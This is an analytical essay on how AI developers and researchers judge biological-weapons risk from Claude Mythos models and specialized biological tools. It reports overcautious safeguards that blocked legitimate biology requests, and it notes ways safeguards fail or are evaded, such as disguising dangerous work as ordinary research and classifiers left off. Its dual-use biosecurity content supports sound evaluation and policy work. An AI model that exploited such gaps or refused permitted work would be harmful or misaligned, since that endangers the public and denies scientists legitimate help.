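Nobody has measured how much LLMs help experts in a laboratory, but developers still have to decide how tightly to restrict each finished model. Anthropic makes this decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about catastrophic risks, and explains it in a system card, the report it publishes with each new model. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Both times it concluded that the model might help people with basic training make known weapons, but could not replace the experts needed to develop new ones.

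Each model comes in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's judgment of what Mythos can do therefore also covers what Fable could do if its safeguards failed.

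### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and to use them.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic asks whether the model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. The model would reach CB-2 if the team could use it instead and get from design to deployment.

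Anthropic adopted this wording in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold previously referred to a model that could "significantly help" such a team.

The change matters because of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 two months earlier, in June. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. That falls well short of the new wording but comes close to meeting the old wording, although significant help with parts of a project is not the same as significant help toward a finished weapon.

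The new definition is more precise because it specifies who the model would have to replace. But it leaves out the risk from making specialists more productive, which matters if a state program already employs them.

### Automated tasks with preset marks

Anthropic sets a score it considers notable for each automated task. Three of the tasks for Mythos 5.1 concerned known weapons, which CB-1 covers. On two long agent tasks in virology, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio and two other firms, the notable score was 0.80 and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model also far exceeded the expert baseline on VCT. It fell short only on the DNA-order screening test, which Anthropic plans to drop.

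The score of 0.81 was just above the mark of 0.80, but a score of 0.79 would almost certainly have led to the same decision, because Anthropic already treated weaker models as having reached CB-1. Anthropic uses the marks to identify which results deserve attention, and reaching one does not trigger any safeguard by itself.

Anthropic ran two further tasks relevant to CB-2 with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, using unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. In one, the model received 1,000 altered versions of the protein shell of a harmless virus that gene therapists use to deliver DNA. It had to estimate the probability that each would assemble correctly.

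Anthropic scored these estimates with AUROC, a standard measure of the chance that a randomly chosen working shell gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The result would be notable if the model, using only its own reasoning and general software, beat a simple application of an existing biological tool trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5.1 did, and it scored higher than any other model Anthropic tested under those conditions. When the models could train their own tool on public data, Claude Opus 5 sometimes scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1.

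Unlike Dyno's other task, the shell task had no human baseline, so its result shows only that the model's knowledge is more useful than one simple use of one tool.

| Task | Notable if | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Score above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Predicting how virus shells assemble | Average above that of an existing protein tool | Above it |
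| Predicting RNA measurements | Average above the 75th percentile of people | Above the 90th percentile |
| Designing RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of people | Above the 75th percentile |

### RNA design compared with 57 people

RNA, like the related molecule DNA, is a sequence of chemical units. In Dyno's second task, the model received RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but was not told what had been measured. It had to work out how the sequence affected the score, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones that would score as high as possible.

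Dyno has given this task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as from the leading edge of the US labor market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours of computing time, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

The prediction score measures how well the predicted ranking matches the true one. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random ranking. The design score is the true value of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic set two thresholds for each score: an average above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and an average above the best participant.

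Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both. On prediction it also passed the 90th percentile, meaning only about five or six of the 57 human participants did better, and one of its eight attempts beat them all. Anthropic concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on tasks of this kind. That is fair if "top" means the best tenth or quarter, but too strong if it means the single best participant, whom the model did not beat on average.

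The best of eight attempts is also less useful than it sounds, because Dyno knew the right answers and could use them to identify it. A team working on a new problem would have to test all the proposals in a laboratory to find the best one.

Anthropic has found that its original measures no longer separate recent models well. It now also reports how well a model predicts the highest-scoring sequences and how good its typical design is, but has not set marks for these new measures. It keeps the marks on the original measures, although they reveal the least about the latest models, so that results stay comparable with earlier system cards and with the human participants, who competed on those measures.

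Anthropic calls both of Dyno's tasks "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design or assess novel sequences. Since Mythos 5.1 passed, Anthropic could not use the automated tasks to rule out CB-2 and had to rely on watching people work with the model.

### The defensive planning exercise

Frontier Design Group ran an exercise that came closer to the wording of CB-2, because it tested whether the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. The exercise paired five PhD biologists, two specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, with experts in using LLMs. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered pathogen, and independent experts graded the plans.

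The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and scored highest for innovation. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical details, including a drawback of combining certain resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

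Five teams are too few to measure that advantage. Two specialist teams can be placed among five in ten ways, so they would take the top two places one time in ten even if expertise made no difference. Because the exercise could not have produced convincing evidence that specialists do better, its failure to do so is weak evidence that they don't.

The specialists also had access to the model. To test whether it can replace a specialist, evaluators would need to compare generalists who have the model with specialists who do not. When everyone has it, similar scores could mean that the model raised the generalists to the specialists' level, or that all five teams submitted similar plans because the model wrote most of each one. The second explanation is plausible, since Anthropic found elsewhere that Mythos 5.1 tends to produce the same design however people prompt it.

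Even so, this result points more clearly toward CB-2 than any other published evidence on Mythos 5.1. The scenario was defensive, but planning a defense against an engineered pathogen requires some of the same skills as planning an attack.

### Why Anthropic chose CB-1 and not CB-2

For CB-1, Anthropic relied mostly on precedent. It says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether any model passes this threshold. But Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively" treated as passing, so Anthropic treated it the same way. This required little change because the safeguards for CB-1 were already in place, and Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold in such cases. It considers the remaining risk low, "but still not negligible".

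Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold because of four weaknesses on open-ended problems. It recombines published ideas well but rarely produces new ones. It accepts whatever approach the user suggests, and its plans are too optimistic until someone challenges them. It sometimes misreports what a real paper found, though it almost never invents citations any more. It also gives estimates without saying how uncertain they are, and makes plans that ignore limits the user has specified, such as the size of the laboratory. In red-teaming, biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist.

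The argument connecting these weaknesses to CB-2 is that people need expertise to notice them. If a team still has to hire a specialist to check the model's work, the model has not replaced the specialist. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others left them in their work. Better prompts and supporting software helped somewhat but did not remove the model's gaps in ideas and knowledge.

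This is a good argument, though the planning exercise, in which generalists did almost as well as specialists, is some evidence against it. Both can be right if mistakes matter more in practice than on paper. Overlooking the drawback of combining resistance genes may have lost a team a few marks, but it could have wasted years in a real breeding program, and graders can't observe that difference in a written plan.

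Much of the evidence about the model's weaknesses came from the earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. If that version did have worse judgment, the evidence would make the released model look further from CB-2 than it is, which would favor the conclusion Anthropic reached. However, Anthropic also saw similar weaknesses in the final version.

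### Claude Mythos 5.2

The November decision followed the same pattern, with somewhat higher numbers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main biology results from the system card. Teams again had 16 hours to write a plan with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other involved rare-earth elements.

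Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. That is almost 80% more than the estimate of 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model that Anthropic released in September. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, seven and a half times as long as the teams had.

These are estimates of time saved, and nobody tried to reproduce the work. Comparing the two models also assumes that the graders applied the same standard to both. The participants' own opinions are estimates too. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. That is consistent with the graders' estimate, which implies that the same people could have finished in three weeks without it.

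The plans were not very practical. Graders rated feasibility out of 10, and no plan written with any model so far has scored above 3. The plan with the best overall rating came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it cited papers that were only loosely relevant and misidentified small variations on existing work as new ideas.

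The time saved and the feasibility rating measure different things, since a model can save weeks of reading and calculation on a plan that would still fail. The feasibility rating matters more for CB-2, because a world-leading specialist is valuable mainly for knowing what will work. The time saved matters more for a team that already has such a specialist, and the current wording of CB-2 largely leaves out that kind of help.

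The teams also reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. If so, the ratings may underestimate what a team with better software could do.

Anthropic again treated the model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees. He describes the results as a modest improvement all around and sees only a small chance that this step crossed the CB-2 threshold.

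### Objections to the decisions

Most critics of these decisions accept the conclusions but object to how Anthropic reached them. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but they were concerned that so much depended on the subjective judgments of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three of the experts assessed chemistry. Two of them rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero.

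Small panels are a particular problem when the finding is that no expert saw something. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five qualified experts would get a rare and crucial insight from the model. The chance that no one on a panel would get such an insight is about 51% for three experts (0.8³), 17% for eight, and 0.1% for thirty. So even if no expert on a small panel rated the model as world-leading, there is a fair chance that some other experts would.

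The reviewers also objected to the unequal budgets in the RNA task. A million tokens cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price, while the reviewers estimated that two hours of a suitable scientist's time would cost at least $300. Anthropic's own results give this objection some support. When it gave Mythos 5.1 a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts, the model improved on every measure. But Anthropic changed the budget and added the reports at the same time, so the reports may explain more of the improvement than the larger budget does.

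A larger budget might have let the model outperform the best human participant, but it probably would not have changed the decision, because Mythos 5.1 already did so well on the RNA task that its score could not be used to rule out CB-2. The size of the expert panels is a more serious problem, because the decision depended on what those experts found.

The third objection is that nobody outside Anthropic checked its conclusion about biology, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing its models. SecureBio wrote several of the tests, Dyno graded the RNA task and Frontier Design Group ran the planning exercise, but Anthropic alone weighed the results.

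Anthropic makes more use of outside assessment for the risk that its models could automate AI research. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do this before the model's release, under an unpaid agreement, and published its own conclusions. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR had also assessed Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published no comparable outside judgment of Mythos 5.1's biological abilities, even though it relied more on subjective evidence in assessing them.

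Mowshowitz raises the most basic problem, that Anthropic has not stated what result would lead it to declare CB-2. In his account, the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression. He thinks this usually produces good decisions but doubts it will give advance warning when someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses. Each model is a little better than the last, so no single comparison looks alarming.

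Anthropic set cutoffs in advance for its trials of Mythos Preview with biologists, but not for the Mythos 5.1 planning exercise. Graders in that exercise could not tell generalists from specialists, a result that would have met the standard for concern if Anthropic had chosen that standard beforehand. Anthropic could still say which combination of results would change its mind, even though it could reasonably argue that CB-2 is too complicated for one number and that a small exercise would sometimes reach a fixed cutoff by chance.

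As a partial solution, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes keeping the two existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. The essay observes that Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 even though the model had not crossed CB-2, so many real decisions happen between the two thresholds. Evaluators could detect the removal of one bottleneck much sooner than they could establish that a model had replaced a specialist entirely, but they would still have to decide which bottlenecks matter most.

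### Precautions and outside review

Anthropic acknowledges much of this uncertainty. It writes that short automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, and that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. Its main response is to act more cautiously than its formal decision requires. It has not designated Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 as CB-2, but it restricts access to dual-use research biology on both more tightly than on weaker models such as Opus 5.

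This makes a wrong decision about CB-2 less harmful. If Mythos 5.1 can replace a specialist, most users still cannot get that help from Fable 5.1 without defeating its safeguards. The restrictions also hinder legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

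Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why the company remains cautious about such work. Dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom. Sophisticated actors can exploit this to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

Anthropic relaxes the precaution in some cases, which weakens it. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company currently provides the model to a set of vetted organizations. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, the kind of applicant most able to look legitimate, so a lot depends on the vetting. Safeguards can also fail to run. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were not running on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap covering 133 million chats.

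Precaution also doesn't show whether the original judgment was right. For a way to check it, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 point to SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic Risk Report. The review describes how an outside assessor could see the unpublished data behind a decision, ask follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions about the risk. The assessor could then check whether Anthropic had described the expert ratings fairly and whether it had left out awkward results.

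This would only partly solve the problem, because an assessor who reads a developer's data can find errors of interpretation but cannot make up for tests the developer never ran. Even a thorough review of Anthropic's August Risk Report would not cover Mythos 5.1 or 5.2, because the report covers the company's models as of July 15. The reviewers want similar assessments for every major release.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

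OpenAI's thresholds resemble Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline does not rise with each new model. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This is much like Anthropic's reasoning on CB-1.

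Google DeepMind has an "alert threshold" below its main threshold for biology, somewhat like the intermediate warning levels that the LessWrong essay proposes. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and it added protections while it continued to study whether the model had reached the main one. Ho and Berg found that Google DeepMind relied more than Anthropic on automatically marked questions at the time. This made its decisions easier to repeat but more dependent on what a written test can measure. Both companies have released much stronger models since then.

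Meta judged Code World Model, a small programming model whose weights anyone can download, against thresholds that are also called CB1 and CB2 but differ from Anthropic's. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), CB1 concerns the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 concerns the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people.

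Meta compared Code World Model with three open models that people could already download, rather than trying to establish how dangerous it was in absolute terms. It ran question sets on all four models, including VCT and its own private tests. Code World Model consistently did no better than the others, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of either outcome.

This gives Meta a fairly clear idea of which result would have caused concern, which Mowshowitz finds missing at Anthropic. Meta also doesn't need a theory of how test scores translate into harm, because a model no better than existing ones should add little risk, whatever the scores mean. But the standard depends on what other developers have already released. If they release something dangerous, an equally dangerous model will pass. Several developers could also each release a model only slightly better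 than the last, and the total increase could be large even though every comparison looked harmless.

Meta did not retrain Code World Model to bring out harmful abilities, because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing LLMs. That assumption is questionable for a model that anyone can download, since one expert could retrain it and share the result with people who lack that skill.

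## The Global Risk Index for specialized biological tools

Developers' thresholds cover a small number of LLMs from a few large companies, while biological tools come from universities and companies around the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools to identify which tools most need a closer look. The researchers relied on published evidence and expert judgment instead of testing the tools.

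### Why biological tools are hard to test

An evaluator can ask an LLM a question and read the answer, but a biological tool might take a protein's sequence and return a predicted shape, a score or a new sequence. Nobody can tell whether a new protein would work just by reading its sequence. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, notes that scientists currently have to make the protein and test it in a laboratory. If the protein might be dangerous, testing it could cause an accident, so the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations.

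Some tests can be run entirely on a computer. For one genomic model, evaluators used an existing benchmark that measures how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins. This approach is inexpensive and safe, but good predictions about known proteins do not guarantee that the model's new designs would work.

The variety of tools is another obstacle. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* (Smith, Rose and colleagues, Centre for Long-Term Resilience) observes that a test for software that designs proteins would be useless for software that assembles genomes. Each kind of tool also takes different expertise to run well, so an evaluator may get a poor result by using the tool badly.

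Evaluators could limit testing to the riskiest tools, but they would first have to identify them. Governments often identify leading LLMs by the amount of computation used in training, but this method works poorly for biological tools. Smith and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes and took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10²³ operations. That is over thirty times what AlphaFold 2 needed, so a model could lead its field and stay far below the threshold.

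A test can also be hazardous. To find out whether a tool can complete a step toward a weapon, someone has to work out what the step involves and write it down. Anyone who obtains the test then has that information.

### The case for reading before testing

Smith and colleagues recommend that the UK government start with risk assessments based on scientific literature and discussions with experts. These assessments cost less than tests, so they can cover many more tools, and they help identify which types of tool to test. If the literature doesn't answer an important question about a high-risk type, experts could red-team some of those tools and turn what they learn into automated tests. If the literature contains enough information for a decision, Smith and colleagues think testing is unlikely to be worth the cost and potential hazard.

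Other papers have proposed similar approaches. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of UK AI regulation, suggests that governments might do better to start with literature-based assessments and voluntary guidelines than with mandatory rules. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-phase process in which research institutions identify possible misuse, weigh risks against benefits, and then keep reviewing the decision.

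This is a convincing argument for starting with a literature review, but a less convincing one for relying on the review alone. A review can find only what someone has tried and published. Most scientists who build a tool want to show that it is useful and have little reason to look for harmful abilities, so a review may miss them.

Papers can also overstate a tool's capabilities, because the experimenters knew the tool well and chose problems that suited it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a periodic survey of expert opinion, reports that large biological models still struggle with cases that differ significantly from their training data. A tool that does well in its own paper may therefore do badly on an attacker's problem.

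### How the researchers narrowed down 1,131 tools

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by one of RAND Europe's researchers, describes how the project worked. The team first defined eight categories:

- viral vector design (making modified viruses that carry genes into cells)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
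- prediction of pathogens' properties
- immune system modeling and vaccine design
- prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts
- experimental design, simulation and automation.

A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The literature search alone would have missed about a fifth of them. Chan and colleagues give a total of 1,107 for what appears to be the same survey. They add that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

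The team then picked out 367 tools that might be among the most advanced of their kind and chose a "minimal set" of 57 to rate, aiming for a variety of tasks, technical designs and abilities relevant to misuse. The full list came from 76 countries and the final 57 from 24, so no single government could regulate all of them.

The researchers chose the 57 tools for their ability and variety rather than at random, so the share rated high-risk is weak evidence about the other 1,074. Some of those may be dangerous tools that the researchers left out for being too similar to one already on the list.

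### Ratings and risk bands

The Global Risk Index rates each of the 57 tools on what it could contribute to harm (misuse-relevant capability), how well developed it is (maturity) and how easily people can get it (availability), then combines the ratings into a composite score. A tool with worrying abilities might still be a low priority if it is an early prototype or only a few approved scientists can use it.

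| Risk band | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The bands indicate priorities for action, not the chance that someone will use a tool for harm. A tool in the "No immediate action" band isn't necessarily harmless, since a developer could later improve it or make it public.

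A composite score can hide important differences. On an invented scale from 1 to 5, one tool might score 5 for capability and 1 for availability, while another scores 3 for both. Their averages are the same, but the first tool needs good security to keep it restricted, while the second is already easy to get. Multiplying the scores instead would give 5 for the first tool and 9 for the second, so the ranking can depend on how the researchers combine the ratings.

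The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that 61.5% of the tools in the top band (8 of 13) were fully open source. Being open source makes these tools hard to control, but their large share of the band isn't evidence that open tools have more dangerous abilities. Availability counts toward the score, so we would expect many open tools in the top band even if they were no more capable than the others.

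Chan and colleagues report that misuse-relevant capability and accessibility are not correlated. This finding is more informative, and it suggests that developers do not generally restrict their tools more tightly when the potential for misuse is greater. However, if the comparison covered only the 57 rated tools, it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon paper by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), reports that protein engineering had the most tools that needed immediate action. Protein engineering and small biomolecule design also account for nearly half of the models in the public dataset described in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. The high count may therefore reflect the number of protein tools more than the danger of a typical one.

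### Subjective ratings and undisclosed tools

The ratings depend heavily on judgment. Two experts could read the same paper and disagree about whether a tool is mature or how much it would help an attacker. The index covers so few tools that rating three of them red instead of amber would have raised the share in the top band from 23% to 28%.

Pannu and colleagues warn that evaluations will be "overly subjective and inconsistent" without concrete ways to measure dangerous capabilities. They see the ability to standardize question sets and computer tasks as an advantage. The Index's experts followed a structured procedure, which should make them more consistent. But experts can apply criteria consistently and still be wrong about what a tool can do.

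Outsiders also cannot check most of the ratings, because the public version of the Index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues think this is a deliberate precaution. A public ranking would save an attacker the work of comparing hundreds of tools, and because many of the tools are open source, their developers could not withdraw them in response.

When Manlangit and colleagues tried to find out which laws cover the tools that the Index rates, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data, which included 361 protein engineering models. They could assign only 103 of these to a country, and some influential models were missing. They could not tell how well their list matched the one used for the Index.

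Secrecy is easier to justify for the ratings than for the existence of the tools. Most of the 1,131 tools came from a literature search that others could repeat, but the judgment about which ones matter for misuse is new information. Withholding the ratings seems reasonable, though it means the public has to take the percentages largely on trust.

Independent experts could check the ratings without publishing them. Pannu and colleagues suggest that governments consider building secure private systems where AI developers could share biosecurity evaluations with each other and with their own governments. A similar system for the Index would let other specialists look for mistakes, but it would need to include university scientists, who develop many of the tools.

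### The Risk Index Observatory

The ratings may also become outdated quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a new assessment could cover a very different list. Even an unchanged tool may need a new rating if its developer publishes code that was previously restricted.

Biological tools have not necessarily become much more dangerous since then. The experts in NTI's spring 2026 survey described the period as one of continued refinement without fundamental shifts. But one new open-source tool in the survey was about ten times as fast as its predecessor, which could make it practical for people with less computing power.

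RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* acknowledges that existing assessments are "mostly static and descriptive". RAND is therefore developing the observatory, a platform that it will update continuously. It plans to use software to search the web for new tools, and a specialized language model to read their technical descriptions and flag tools for experts to review. The experts would then assess each flagged tool's capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse.

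RAND intends to publish summaries on a public website and give trusted governments access to more detailed assessments. Officials could then learn about a specific risk without RAND publishing a list of dangerous tools, but everyone else would still find the ratings difficult to check.

Automation should help RAND find new tools sooner, but a language model, like a human reviewer, may miss a harmful ability that a tool's technical description leaves out. The first screening is especially important because experts may never see a tool that the software wrongly ranks as a low priority.

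RAND is also planning a calculator for developers. They would enter a tool's characteristics and how they intend to release it, then receive a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. Developers could use it before releasing a tool, while they can still restrict access. RAND says the calculator will not be a safety certificate, which is sensible because the result will depend on what developers know about their tools and are willing to report.

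### Starting from dangerous capabilities

The Index starts with tools and assesses the harm each could enable, whereas Pannu and colleagues propose starting with a short list of dangerous capabilities and identifying which models have them. They take the list from categories of research that scientists and US policymakers had already identified as risky. They rank highest the capabilities that could enable, accelerate or simplify the creation of something transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar outbreak in animals or plants.

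They chose this priority because of the scale of the possible harm, and acknowledge that it departs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to common but less severe accidents. Smith and colleagues note that nobody knows which step in developing a biological weapon is the main bottleneck, but an evaluator does not need to know this to decide that pandemics are worse than harms that cannot spread.

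Pannu and colleagues also advise against organizing evaluations around lists of known pathogens. Such lists are clear and easy to enforce, but they can give a false sense of security when scientists can combine parts of different organisms. They don't want evaluators to start from specific attack scenarios either, because they doubt anyone can predict how people will misuse biology. Ackerman and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and build their questions from the tasks an attacker would have to complete.

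A list of capabilities should stay useful longer than a list of tools, because a newly released tool does not change which capabilities are dangerous. It also gives evaluators something definite to measure. When Pannu and colleagues wrote their paper, only one of the example capabilities they listed had been fully realized and scientifically validated. They point out that it would be very useful to find that most models lack these capabilities, because most research could then continue without extra restrictions.

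Many of the tests needed to measure the listed capabilities do not exist yet, and some would require laboratory work. Evaluators can therefore use a literature review to cover the whole field now, and use the list of capabilities to decide what to measure once they have safe tests.

### RAND's "if-then" thresholds

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to set thresholds in advance and decide what should happen when a model reaches one. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published on December 8, develops this idea into an "if-then" framework. The framework links specific hazardous capabilities of biological tools to risk thresholds, and those thresholds to policy responses, including steps policymakers can take to prepare before AI capabilities advance.

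A flood plan works in much the same way. If a river reaches a marked height, the city closes a road without having to estimate the damage first. Participants in an earlier workshop, described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, favored this approach because it allows timely action "even when full risk quantification is impractical".

Setting the response in advance also makes it harder to explain away an alarming result. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for not stating what evidence would lead it to declare that a model had reached CB-2. An if-then rule would require Anthropic to specify that evidence beforehand, although experts would still disagree about where to set the threshold.

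For biological tools, it is less clear who would act once a threshold is crossed. Anthropic tests its own models and can restrict them. But if a university group released a biological tool in one country and researchers in another discovered that it had crossed a threshold, the government of either country might not have the authority to act. Berke and colleagues note that no existing mechanism ties protective measures to specific advances in these technologies.

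A threshold is most useful when someone tests the tool before release, because once people have downloaded it, governments have to rely on other defenses, such as screening DNA orders. Such testing is difficult, and the workshop participants also called for safe proxy environments in which to do it.

### LLM agents that operate biological tools

Many biological tools are hard to use because a person may need to write code, prepare data in an unusual format and interpret technical results. This has limited who can misuse them, but LLM agents can now do some of this work.

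*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether seven LLM agents with web access could choose suitable tools for various purposes. Each of the 61 questions had a multiple-choice version and an open-ended one, and each agent attempted every version three times. The multiple-choice version had 53 options, so an agent that guessed would rarely be right.

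Thirty-two of the questions asked which tool performs a particular function, such as designing a protein. Many of the models scored close to 80% on these in both formats. All of them did worse on the other 29, which described a biological goal and required the agent to work out what kind of tool it needed. Refusals explain part of this drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The two groups of questions also covered different problems, so the gap does not measure exactly how much harder it is to reason from a goal.

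Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools that the Index rated as high priorities. The agents could often complete basic tasks, but most could not do so every time. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes made while working unsupervised. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably improve its results, so even an expert might not know how best to instruct it.

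The study provides good evidence that agents can help people find and start using these tools, but much less evidence that people could use the results to cause harm, because the researchers did not check whether any of the proteins would work. They also tested only the early steps, and a full design project would involve filtering many candidates and testing them in a laboratory. Models with restricted weights often refused tasks involving viral proteins.

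Even partial success is a problem for separate ratings. The Index rates a tool's availability, but a tool that only specialists can run becomes more accessible if an agent can run it for a beginner. Zakaria similarly warns that technical complexity does not guarantee safety and that the risk changes fundamentally when people connect biological tools to general-purpose AI.

Restricting a tool may also offer less protection than its availability rating suggests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate some functions of restricted tools from public information. Leaving data out of training does not guarantee that a capability stays absent. The Forum also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards in individual tools are unlikely to be enough on their own when an agent operates those tools.

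Testing an LLM without specialized software could also underestimate the risk, because an LLM that designs proteins poorly by itself may do much better with that software. The Forum therefore recommends evaluating agents and biological tools together, including how well agents choose tools, carry out tasks with several steps and improve on their first results.

Evaluators cannot test every combination of agents and tools. Seven agents and 57 tools make 399 pairs, or more than 11,000 combinations if an agent can use two tools together. The Index can still help evaluators choose which combinations to test, as it did when Lee and colleagues selected the two tools for their study. But a tool's low individual rating is not enough reason to ignore it, because the rating does not cover what an agent could do by combining that tool with others.

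## BioTIER and the measurement of safeguards

The Global Risk Index gives a biological tool a lower priority if few people can get it. Almost anyone may be able to use an LLM but not all of its capabilities, because the developer has trained it to refuse some requests or added filters that block them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also covers changes to training that keep a model from learning hazardous information. The Forum does not say which combination of these safeguards works best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to attack.

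A capable model with strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker model with none. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capable model could substantially help half of the people who ask it for dangerous assistance, but its safeguards stop 95% of them. It would then help 2.5% of those who ask. A weaker model that could help only 10% but refused nobody would help four times as many.

Capability tests cannot measure this residual risk, especially when evaluators remove the safeguards first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so they have the same capability but different residual risks. SecureBio therefore asks developers for two versions of each model, one as close as possible to what users will get and one without safety filters or safety training.

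### Two kinds of refusal error

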